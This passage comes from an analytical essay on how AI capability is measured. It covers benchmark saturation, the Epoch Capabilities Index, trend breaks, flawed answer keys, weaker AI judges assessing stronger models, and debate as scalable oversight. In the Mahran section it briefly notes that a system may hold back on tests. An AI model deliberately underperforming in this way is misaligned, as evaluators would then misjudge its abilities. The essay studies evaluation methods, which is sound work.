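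Catching this takes some mathematical knowledge, but far less than finding or following a deep proof. One of OpenAI's October papers spends 199 pages proving that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a region that mathematicians had never been able to rule out. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement takes nine lines and relies on a standard definition from Lean's public library. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself followed in November, with a four-page announcement and, according to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026), 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could read all of that, but judging the result doesn't require it. The statement of VP ≠ VNP takes more inspection than the zeta result's, since it involves circuits, their size and families of polynomials, but the definitions are still a small part of the whole.

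Only 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete formal proof. The rest need a reader who can follow the argument. Within days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

### How little a solved problem measures

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* aptly describes AI's contributions to research mathematics as an "existence proof". A solved problem shows that a system can do at least that much, but an unsolved one shows very little, since the system might succeed on another attempt or with more computing time.

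The lower bound also applies to the whole system rather than to the model alone. People chose the problems and sometimes worked on them with the model. OpenAI's zeta result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing. If the next model solves a harder problem after a longer search, outsiders can't easily tell how much of the improvement is due to the model.

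Success rates are also hard to interpret. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and the model solved 372 of them, or 9%, wholly or in part. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. The obvious explanation for the difference is that the problems were different, not that the model got worse. Without the total number of problems, outsiders could not have calculated a rate. Even a model that solved one problem in a hundred could produce hundreds of solutions if its makers tried enough problems and published only the successes.

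Solved problems also differ in difficulty, so counting them can give a false picture of how fast ability is rising. Suppose four generations of models have abilities of 10, 12, 14 and 16, and there are ten famous open problems, one with a difficulty of 13 and nine with difficulties between 15 and 16. The four generations solve 0, 0, 1 and 10 of them. Ability rose by the same amount each time, but an observer who counts solutions would see a sudden jump in the last generation. This is the opposite of the illusion that Goedecke describes, and it could partly explain the burst of results in 2026. Such a count is also useless for comparing the models in his own example, because GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would all solve none or almost none of the hundred most-discussed open problems.

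Perhaps we should weight each problem by its importance. Epoch AI tries to sort its problems into tiers of significance, but has to rely on mathematicians' opinions to do so. Even when a proof checker can verify the answers, experts still have to judge how important the questions are.

Some theorems include a number that allows a direct comparison. Anyone who can compare fractions can see that Anthropic's bound for the permanent is stronger than OpenAI's, because it has 4/3 where OpenAI's has 5/4. But the difference of 1/12 doesn't measure how far ahead Anthropic's model was, and a single pair of theorems is weak evidence even about which model is better at mathematics.

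### Work with no quick check

Much work falls between a proof and an essay because people can check only part of it. They can see whether a program runs, but a program that runs may still fail on an untested input or be impossible for the next programmer to maintain. Goedecke's slow trials on real work are also partial checks. He gives a model a task he is already working on himself, so he loses little time if it fails, and if it succeeds he may learn of something he missed.

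Advice, business strategy and most writing can't be tested the way a program can, by running it. A reader has to judge the text, which has the same problems as blind votes. Later events sometimes show how good the text was, but that can take years. For example, if a better model's advice raised a new company's chance of surviving for five years from 50% to 55%, that would be a valuable improvement. But to have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need to randomly assign about 1,560 companies to each model's advice and wait five years. If developers went on releasing models every few months, both models would be long out of date by then.

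Research taste, the ability to choose questions worth working on, has the same problem even in mathematics. A computer can check that a theorem is true on the day a model proves it, but whether the theorem matters depends on what other people later do with it. In an update to *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, though he has no doubt that practical uses would follow if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas in all 372 papers. If he is right, some of the evidence about how good those results are does not exist yet.

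Quicker signs are available, such as whether clients are satisfied a week after getting advice or whether other researchers find a proposed project promising, but these are also impressions. Someone would have to wait for the real outcomes at least once to learn how well the quick signs predict them, and the result might not hold for a later model whose advice sounded more convincing.

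## How test scores show steady progress and hide it

Most people can't wait five years to find out whether a model gives good advice, so they compare models by benchmark scores. But even with a perfect answer key, a single benchmark can make steady progress look like a burst followed by a plateau.

### Equal steps on one test

Suppose five models are each two units of ability above the one before. They are scored on a test whose scores follow the S-curve used in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with a slope of 1. The third model's ability equals the test's difficulty. The bottom row shows the same models' scores on a second test that is four units harder.

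| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability relative to the first test | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Score on the first test | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Score on the harder test | 0.03% | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% |

On the first test the gains are 10 points, 38, 38 and 10, so someone who follows only that test sees a slow start, rapid progress and then a slowdown. On the harder test, scores barely change for three generations and then rise sharply. The step from the fourth model to the fifth is the same size as every other step, but it appears as a slowdown on the first test and as the biggest gain so far on the harder one.

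Anyone who knows the shape of the curve can undo this distortion by converting the percentages to odds. Each step multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 7.4, including the last one, which raises them from about 7:1 to about 55:1.

Chance limits how well this correction works. To have an 80% chance of showing that one model is better than another, by the same standard as in the blind comparisons, testers need about 20 questions for the third and fourth models and about 95 for the fourth and fifth. A sixth model, another two units up, would score 99.8%, and separating it from the fifth would take about 650 questions, which is more than most benchmarks have.

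### How many tests are used up

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically similar and close to the maximum. If the scores are similar but well below the maximum, they call the benchmark stagnant, because a new kind of model may still spread the scores out again. Of 60 widely used text benchmarks, 29 had a high or very high saturation index.

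The index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference.

When the top five models have similar scores, R is close to 0 and S is close to 1. The index doesn't measure whether those scores are near the ceiling, so some of the 29 may be stagnant rather than saturated.

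The figure of nearly half also depends on how the researchers counted questions. A few benchmarks are so large that chance hardly affects their scores, and to stop these from dominating, the researchers replaced each test's number of questions with its square root. A test with 400 questions therefore counts as having 20. If the best model scores 92% on it and the fifth-best 88%, the index is 0.84, which is high, but it would be only 0.03 if all 400 questions counted. When the researchers used the full counts instead, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same one of the five categories. So the study is better evidence about which tests are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

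Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, though the trend was weak. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that keeping the questions secret helps prevent saturation. That would count against Goedecke's suspicion that companies get high scores by training on test material, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Tests written by experts took longer to saturate than others of similar age, and the researchers mention ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning puzzles, as one that had resisted saturation.

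*Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of that series, as a test of how efficiently agents learn unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%. By November, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

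The second of those scores used the same model as the first, so nearly 30 points came from the software around it. The choice of setup can even change the ranking. Mowshowitz gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79% on the standard setup, ahead of Astra, but a reader who saw only Astra's 100% would think Astra was the better model.

Scores on FrontierMath, the test on which GPT-4o scored 0%, rose almost as fast. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier in early 2026, and Fable 5, released in June, scored 88% on a revised version of it. The two models are only about 12 points apart on the ECI, so a gap that covers most of one test's range is a modest part of that longer scale.

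### Joining tests together

Epoch AI handles saturation by linking old tests to new ones through models scored on both, so that a new test can replace an old one that is no longer useful.

Suppose an old model took only an easy test and scored 50%, and a new model took only a hard test and also scored 50%. A third model took both, and scored 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. On a curve with a slope of 1, the third model's ability is two units above the easy test's difficulty and two units below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore four units harder, and the new model is four units above the old one, although the two models took no test in common.

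The link between the tests is much less reliable when the linking model scores near 0% or 100%. If it answered only two of 100 hard questions correctly, one fewer correct answer would make the hard test seem 0.7 units harder. Near 50%, one answer changes the estimate by only about 0.04 units. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most models tested on them scored poorly.

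Perfect scores cause a similar problem at the other end. The S-curve never reaches 100%, so no finite ability corresponds to a perfect score, and whoever fits the curve may have to replace 100% with a slightly lower score. On a curve with a slope of 1, replacing it with 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the test's difficulty, while 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. In 2026 Epoch AI moved the ECI to a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty according to Barry (2026) in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of replacement score affects the new index. This choice will probably matter more as more tests saturate.

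Such models are also hard to fit when few AI systems have taken the test. A school exam may have thousands of test-takers and fifty questions, while an AI benchmark may have thousands of questions and a few dozen AI systems, many of them closely related. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tried four ways of estimating abilities in 18,000 simulated situations of this kind, based on six real benchmarks. The traditional methods sometimes failed with so many questions. The faster methods could handle them, but their rankings and their estimates of the questions were unreliable when the systems were few or unevenly spread.

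*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested only 15 models but tried a formula that gives each question its own slope, for which the usual advice is to have at least 200 test-takers. After two million evaluations, the fit had still not converged. Its estimates of ability ran from −15.9 to 11.1, which is far too wide, since on a question with a slope of 1, ten units can raise the chance of a correct answer from 1% to more than 99%. The distances between models were therefore unreliable, but their ranking was nearly intact, with a correlation of 0.986.

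The ECI is in a better position because it covers about 200 models. Its formula also predicts scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues report an average R² of 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's models did the reverse.

A single number hides such differences. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the whole index, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 on software engineering. If Epoch AI had included more programming tests and fewer mathematical ones, Fable 5.1 might well have come first. *Position* points out that, under item response theory, even models with equal scores on the same test can get different estimates of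 ability depending on which questions they miss, because some questions count for more than others.

### What the long scale shows

Epoch AI used data from September 1, 2026 to draw a straight line through the record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Fable 5 in June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for a similar line through the earlier models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

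The index is much better at showing such a trend than at comparing models with similar scores. Fable 5 took the record from GPT-5.5 Pro with 162.5 points against 161.7, but the 90% intervals for the two scores are almost the same (159.3 to 165.8 and 159.0 to 164.9), so we can't tell from these figures which model is better. But over the 21 months from o1-mini to Fable 5, the record rose by 26 points, far more than the uncertainty in either score.

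On an earlier version of the index, which Epoch AI extended back to 2021, Goedecke's three models score 118.6 (GPT-3.5), 125.8 (GPT-4) and 150 (GPT-5). GPT-4 is about 7 points above GPT-3.5, and GPT-5 is about 24 points above GPT-4, more than three times as far. This is partly because more time passed between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but the gain per year also rose, from about 7 points to 10.

This counts against the view that GPT-5 was a disappointment, though the figures for the older models are rough. The interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122, and the one for GPT-4 from 115 to 133. If GPT-3.5 was at 105 and GPT-4 at 127.5, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was the same size as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The step to GPT-5 would be the smaller one only if the errors were even larger.

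In November 2026 Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a few days later. Epoch AI's trend line, extended to that week, predicted about 168, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2's score is at the very top of that interval, which could be the first sign of faster progress.

But the scale itself may have shifted. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11 gave GPT-6 Astra 169 points, three more than Lee's figure for the same model. The change of method or new test results may explain the difference. If all scores near the top of the scale rose by three points, Fable 5.2 would have scored about 171 on the old scale, well inside the interval. Any comparison of the November record with the September trend line has to allow for this possible shift, which is about as large as the progress the trend predicts in eleven weeks.

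### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The difference between 6 and 14 points a year suggests that progress got faster. To test this, Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a record score between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, tried 5,000 dates for the break, and kept the date with the smallest errors. That date was April 8, 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

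Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so the improvement has to be large enough to justify the extra complexity. Epoch AI used two standard measures that penalise a formula for each number that has to be estimated. Both favoured two lines, one by odds of about 13 to 1 and the other by about 6 to 1. When the researchers repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, two lines did better 80% to 90% of the time. This is decent evidence that the pace changed, but the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and it could have begun anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024.

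OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, just after the interval ends, which slightly weakens the usual explanation that reasoning models caused the acceleration. Epoch AI says only that the acceleration "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. METR's time horizons start growing faster in October 2024, which fits the explanation better.

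A sceptic could argue that the acceleration in scores comes from the tests rather than the models. Since 2024, researchers have written many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, that separate models more sharply than the old ones did. If models improve steadily but researchers switch to much more sensitive tests, scores will start to climb faster.

Scores can rise sharply partly because small differences in accuracy compound over long tasks. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 95% of the time and a better model gets it right 99% of the time. The better model scores four points higher on a one-step test. On tasks that need 20 steps in a row, it scores 82%, compared with 36% for the weaker model.

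The ECI tries to correct for this by giving each benchmark its own slope. A rise from 27% to 73% counts as one unit of ability on a test with a slope of 2, and as two units on a test with a slope of 1. The correction fails if the fitted slopes are wrong. If a test's true slope is 2 but its fitted slope is 1.5, the same rise counts as 1.33 units, and progress looks a third faster than it was.

This may have happened to some extent. The fitting procedure penalises extreme values, which pulls steep slopes down. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones with the penalty, and about twice as steep without it. If the second figure is right, and if all the gains after the break came from new tests and all those before it from old ones, then the speed-up shrinks from about 1.85 times to about 1.4. So the penalty could explain a good part of the acceleration,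 but probably not all of it.

It is also a little odd to call the sharper tests a distortion, because a customer who needs all 20 steps done gained a great deal when the score went from 36% to 82%. Whether progress sped up may depend on whether we care about single steps or finished jobs, which is again the problem of choosing a scale.

### Epoch AI's cross-checks

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for the same bend in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark. The researchers compared eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. They fitted each curve to only the earlier data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another model and repeated the test. This is a good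 safeguard because a flexible curve can fit past data very closely and still predict badly.

Progress sped up on three of the four measures. Two separate lines usually fit the scores best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit about as well, so we can't tell from these data whether the pace changed once or keeps increasing. The researchers also checked that more frequent model releases did not explain the result.

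WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so any acceleration could be hard to detect.

The ruler explanation predicts the same pattern. Each of the three measures that bend, including METR's, combines easier tests with harder ones. METR's joins very short software tasks to much longer ones, and models moved from the short tasks to the long ones at around the time of the bend. WeirdML is a single benchmark, so it has no such join. The agreement between the ECI and METR is therefore weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems, because both could have the same fault.

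To settle the matter, someone could give every important model since GPT-3.5 the same large set of questions, spread evenly from very easy to very hard and including subjects other than mathematics and programming. Epoch AI warns that its three accelerating measures are concentrated in those two fields, where computers can check answers automatically and companies can therefore use reinforcement learning most easily. The safest conclusion is that models probably started improving faster at checkable work in 2024, by an uncertain amount, and that these measures provide little evidence about other work.

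### When models pass the people who write the tests

All these methods need new tests that the best models can't yet pass, and such tests become harder to write as models improve. One difficulty is that errors in the answer key are concentrated in the questions meant to be hardest.

Suppose experts write 1,000 questions, and their answer key is wrong on 5% of them. To make the test difficult, they keep only the questions on which the best current model's answer differs from the key. If the model answers 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly, 190 of those remain. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions remain too, because the model will rarely give the same wrong answer as the key. The finished test has about 240 questions, and the key is wrong on about 21% of them.

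| Sound questions the current model can answer | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Share of the test that is faulty | Score of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% | 79% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 50 | 51% | 49% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 50 | 84% | 16% |

The experts are equally careful in every row, and only the model has improved. In the middle row, a flawless model would score 49%, and people would probably think it had a long way to go. If several companies built flawless models, they would all stay at 49%, which would look like a plateau in AI rather than a fault in the test.

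Real test-writers can have other experts check the disputed questions, which helps as long as those experts can tell who is right. When the questions are too hard for them, the experts, like Dunning's students, know too little to recognize the right answer.

Faulty benchmarks are common. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of their 60 benchmarks, although this includes leaked and ambiguous questions as well as wrong answers. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming tasks, graded automatically by running tests on the model's code. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions. The example would lead us to expect this, since models keep failing a task whose test is broken.

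Comparisons with people are also getting expensive. Akhtar and colleagues chose not to define saturation by human performance partly because good human scores are often impossible to get. METR can't avoid needing human data, because it measures tasks by how long they take people. Suppose it wanted three people to attempt each of 20 new tasks, and each attempt took a professional a month, or 160 hours. The attempts would take 9,600 hours in total, almost five years of full-time work for one person. At $100 an hour they would cost $960,000, and new models would come out before they were all finished.

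Without such tasks, the estimates for the best models become very imprecise. In METR figures that Epoch AI republished, GPT-4 has a time horizon of about 5 minutes (interval 2.5 to 10), and Opus 4.5 has one of 289 minutes (interval 109 to 1,225). The upper limit is less than twice the estimate for GPT-4 but more than four times the estimate for Opus 4.5, because METR had plenty of tasks that were too long for GPT-4 and few that were too long for Opus 4.5.

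If a model passes every task, the test can't put an upper limit on its ability. Suppose METR had ten tasks in its longest group and a model completed all ten. A model that succeeds on 75% of such tasks would do this about 6% of the time, so the result mainly rules out models weaker than that. It can't distinguish a model that succeeds on 95% of them from one that could do tasks ten times as long. This is the reverse of the weak chess player's problem, because the results are all successes and METR has no harder tasks to give the model.

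Ordinary work can still provide a hard enough test. Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, some of its own real tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. So two models that had reached the top of the index still had plenty of room to improve. But most office work has no answer key, so someone has to judge it.

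## Weaker judges reading the work of stronger systems

The judge is often another AI model, which is faster and cheaper than an expert. But when a company releases a model better than all others, every other model that judges it is weaker, and so are many people. Researchers can check whether such a judge is still useful by going back to older models, because harder tests have since shown how capable those models were.

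### Guessing ability from correct work

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes the most direct test. A teacher who gives two students full marks may still be able to tell from their working which would do better in a harder exam. The researchers tested whether an AI judge could do the same for models that had saturated a benchmark.

They grouped models by the half-year in which they came out. Up to eight models from one half-year served as reference models, and the judge had to place eight models from the next half-year, the targets, relative to them. The tasks came from science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity, and the researchers split them in two:

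1. A task counted as easy if the three strongest reference models all solved it. The judge saw up to 100 easy tasks in each subject, and only transcripts in which the model had reached the right answer.
2. All other tasks counted as hard. The judge never saw these. The researchers used them to measure each model's true ability with item response theory.

A transcript is the full record of how a model worked, including its reasoning and its use of software tools. Every transcript was correct, so the judge could not rely on counting errors, as people mostly do when they judge models.

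The judge was itself one of the three strongest reference models. It read two correct transcripts for the same task and said which came from the more capable model, then did so again with the order reversed, in case it favoured whichever came first. The researchers turned these votes into abilities much as chess organisers turn results into ratings:

ln((w + 1)/(n − w + 1)) = k × (θtarget − θreference).

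Here n is the number of comparisons between the two models, w is how many the target won, and k is how strongly the judge's votes respond to a difference in ability. The researchers estimated k from pairs of reference models, whose abilities they knew. If k is 0.9 and the target wins 80 of 100 comparisons, the left side is ln(81/21), or 1.35, so the target is 1.35/0.9 = 1.5 units above the reference model. They repeated this with every reference model and took a weighted average of the results.

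The table shows the average squared error for 16 targets from late 2025 and early 2026. On a task with a slope of 1, one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

| Method | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Assume that each target is as able as the average reference model | 1.37 |
| The judge marks one transcript at a time, from 1 to 10 | 1.01 |
| Software turns each transcript into a list of numbers | 1.01 |
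| Software counts features such as length and expressions of doubt | 0.86 |
| The judge compares two transcripts | 0.26 |

Every model had a perfect score on these transcripts, so the first row is the best that scores alone could do. Comparing transcripts reduced the typical error from about 1.2 units to about 0.5. The improvement was clearest in cybersecurity and in programming, where the squared error fell from 2.14 to 0.14. In science and mathematics, the improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

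The judges in this experiment were weaker than many of the models they judged. In cybersecurity, the judge for early 2026 was Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from late 2025 with an estimated ability of 1.01. All eight targets had higher estimates, from 1.11 to 2.12, though the smallest gaps were within the margin of error. The squared error was still only 0.20, compared with 1.70 for the method in the first row. Across all four subjects, the error did not grow significantly as targets moved further above the strongest reference model, but it did for every other method. With 16 targets per subject, the researchers could have missed some growth.

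The method in the first row is also easy to beat, because it assumes no progress. By the study's overall estimates, the eight new cybersecurity models were on average about 0.9 units above the old ones, but the standard deviation among the new models was only about 0.3. Assuming that progress would continue at its usual pace would probably have beaten the first row too. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a judge can measure progress from one half-year to the next than that it can rank models released together. Goedecke's supposition is about that kind of progress, so measuring it is the more useful ability here.

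Hiding the models' reasoning also made the judge's error three to four times larger in every subject except mathematics, where the change was not significant. Users of closed models rarely see the full reasoning. Even without it, the judge's estimates of programming ability beat the first row for all six closed models the researchers tried, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The judge did worse when the tasks were easy for every model. Some weaker models had failed some of the "easy" tasks, and strong and weak solutions may look most different on those tasks. When the researchers kept only tasks that every model in the period had solved, the squared error rose from 19% of the first row's to 49%. In programming it was still only 19%, but in science, where transcripts are often short, the judge did no better than the first row. A judge may learn little from two perfect answers to a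 question that neither model found difficult.

### When a new kind of model arrives

One of the science questions asked for the two possible energies of a simple quantum system. A weaker model, gpt-oss-20b, called the key fact "classic" and gave the right answer in a few lines. A stronger one, GLM-5.2, derived that fact. The judge preferred GLM-5.2's answer whichever came first, on the grounds that deriving a result takes more understanding than remembering it. But GLM-5.2's derivation wrongly stated that the squares of its two numbers, 1 and −1, add up to 1, and the judge missed the error both times.

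The judge reached the right verdict without checking the physics. It relied on a sign of ability, which probably explains how a judge can rank models above its own level. This method works as long as better models keep showing such signs.

That stopped being true in early 2025, with the first reasoning models. The researchers had judges from late 2024 assess eight new models in mathematics. The squared error was 0.24 for the three that answered directly and 6.20 for the five that reasoned first, whose ability the judge underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. On a task with a slope of 1, an error of that size understates a model's odds of success by a factor of 8 to 20. Over all eight models, the judge did slightly worse than the assumption of no progress (3.97 against 3.41), and anyone relying on it would have seen a plateau in mathematics when ability had in fact jumped.

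Long passages of reasoning explained only part of the judge's error on the reasoning models. When the researchers removed these passages, the error fell to 3.37, still about 14 times the error for the other models.

Another test suggests that a judge's accuracy depends more on whether the models work in a way familiar to it than on whether it is as capable as they are. The researchers predicted the science ability of models from early 2026 using older and older reference models and judges. The error was 0.25 with those from late 2025, 0.47 with those from early 2025, and 10.39 with those from 2023. The error also grew with distance in time when judges assessed models older than the reference models. Targets two half-years away had an average error of 0.59, against 0.14 for those one half-year away, whether they were older or newer.

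The researchers discovered the failure because they had harder tasks to compare the judge's estimates with. A company would most want this method after it had run out of harder tasks, when it could no longer check the estimates this way.

### Why a pass sets a floor and never a ceiling

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, treats the same problem mathematically. He starts from a single axiom, which is that a judge's output depends on an input only through what the judge perceives of it. Write P(s) for what the judge perceives of an input s. Every verdict V then has the form V(s) = g(P(s)) for some rule g, so

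if P(s) = P(s′), then V(s) = V(s′).

A judge who can't tell two inputs apart must give them the same verdict. Inputs that look the same to the judge form a cell, and the cells partition the set of all possible inputs.

Suppose the only inputs are four worked solutions to a problem, one for each combination of sound or flawed reasoning and a final answer of 3 or 8. The judge reads only the final answer, so there are two cells, one for each answer. The judge shows a system each solution in turn and asks for a solution that matches. Ana's system reads the whole solution, Ben's reads only the final answer, and Cara's mistakes every 8 for a 3.

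| Solution shown | What the judge sees | Ana's system | Ben's system | Cara's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, 3 | 3 | Sound, 3 | Sound, 3 | Sound, 3 |
| Flawed, 3 | 3 | Flawed, 3 | Sound, 3 | Sound, 3 |
| Sound, 8 | 8 | Sound, 8 | Sound, 8 | Sound, 3 |
| Flawed, 8 | 8 | Flawed, 8 | Sound, 8 | Sound, 3 |
| Judge's mark | | 4 out of 4 | 4 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |

Cara's system fails because it misses a distinction that the judge draws, so any system that passes must draw at least the judge's distinctions. Ana's system draws more distinctions than Ben's but gets the same mark. Mahran proves that, as long as each cell contains at least one possible reply, no other test this judge can mark would reveal more about which distinctions a system draws. Telling Ana's system from Ben's requires a judge who reads the reasoning. A system may also hold back, which is another reason not to treat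 its results as the limit of its ability.

The floor is lower than it may sound, because it concerns distinctions rather than competence. A program that copies its input would get a perfect score on this test without being able to solve anything.

### How much the axiom assumes

The axiom is hard to reject because Mahran counts as perceived anything in the input that can affect the output. This broad definition also makes the axiom hard to apply, since nobody can list the cells of a real judge. Mahran assumes that the judge and the system carry no memory from one question to the next. The floor is certain only if the judge tries every pair of inputs that the system might confuse, which is impossible for questions in ordinary language.

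The result holds in a weaker form when systems can answer randomly. A system that can't tell two inputs apart could pass on both by guessing, but the chance of this is at most one in four. If the judge tries each input m times, the chance of passing every time is at most 4^(−m), which is less than one in a thousand for m = 5.

A bigger idealisation is that a judge either always separates two inputs or never does. Real judges may notice a difference only some of the time. If a judge picks the better of two solutions 52% of the time, a single verdict is almost worthless, but about 4,900 comparisons would give an 80% chance of showing which system is better, by the same standard as in the blind votes. More comparisons do not correct a consistent bias, and in some of the transcript experiments the estimates got worse as the judge read more tasks.

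The theorem is compatible with the transcript experiment. Mahran asks what a judge's verdict proves about any possible system, while the researchers estimated the ability of real models that mostly resembled earlier ones. Their judge distinguished transcripts that contained a derivation from those that didn't, and the researchers used the known abilities of older models to link such signs to ability. In the example with four solutions, if systems that read the reasoning also tended to write longer replies, the judge could guess from length alone that Ana's was better. The guess would usually be right until someone built a system that read the reasoning and replied briefly.

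### When the judge supplies the answers

Companies and researchers more often use AI judges to mark answers as right or wrong, and a weak judge can do the most damage in this role. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that such a judge can reverse a ranking.

Suppose a judge answers 60 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Four newer models get the same 60 right, plus some of the others, for totals of 70, 80, 90 and 100. If we grade the models against the judge's answers, they score 90, 80, 70 and 60, so the perfect model comes last. As with Dunning's students, a model loses a point for each right answer that differs from the judge's. The scores still differ by 10 points from one model to the next, but they fall as the models improve.

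Real models do not build on each other's right answers so neatly, but the problem still appears in milder form. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to mark the ten leading models of mid-2024 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the resulting ranking was badly out of order, even though the judge answered 79% of the questions correctly itself. Even a judge that agrees closely with the true marks can rank models wrongly. If it agrees on a share r of answers, its estimate of a model's score can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction, so in the worst case it can reliably rank two models only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). For a judge that agrees 95% of the time, this is 10 percentage points, which is more than usually separates leading models.

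Experts can correct some of this bias by marking a small sample themselves. Suppose an AI judge accepts 80% of a model's answers to 10,000 questions. On another 200 questions, it accepts 82% of the answers, but experts mark only 75% as correct. Subtracting this 7-point difference from 80% gives an estimated true score of 73%.

A weak judge limits how much this correction can help. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it marks, even the best correction of this kind can do no better than doubling the number of expert marks. The 200 expert marks would be worth at most 400, however many answers the AI judge reads, and the margin of error would shrink by at most 29%. In their experiments, the gain was usually smaller. The transcript study avoided this limit by assuming that new models resemble old ones, but this left it with no guarantee against bias,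 as its results for the reasoning models showed.

### Errors that a model cannot repair

If judging an answer takes some of the ability needed to produce it, as Kruger and Dunning argued about students, an AI judge should do worst on problems it can't solve. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested something close to this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took strong answers to difficult questions, mostly in programming and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash insert an error, such as a reversed condition in a program. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to repair the answers, with and without feedback that explained how to fix the error. The researchers collected pairs in which only the attempt with feedback had succeeded, so they knew which was better.

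Gemini 3 Flash judged such pairs from the smaller model. It picked the repaired answer 87.7% of the time when it could have repaired the error unaided, and 72.2% when it could have done so only with feedback. So a model that can't repair an error unaided is a worse judge of repairs, but still a useful one. Some of the gap may exist because certain errors are harder to see, whether a model is repairing an answer or judging it.

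A stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had more trouble with pairs by Gemini 3 Flash, a model closer to its own level, and picked the repaired answer only 54.6% of the time. That is better than guessing, since it could also declare a tie, but in the other 45% of cases it either saw no difference or preferred an answer that was still wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that attempts made without feedback more often changed the style of an answer, and that the judge tended to favour such changes, a weakness similar to one in human voters.

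### Giving the judge a critic

A judge who can't find an error may still recognise it when someone points it out. This is the idea behind debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable AI systems argue about an answer, and a less capable judge decides which is right. Interactive proofs have much the same aim.

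Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tried a version of this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A strong model, the proposer, gave a solution and argued for it. A second copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also decided after seeing only the proposer's solution and argument.

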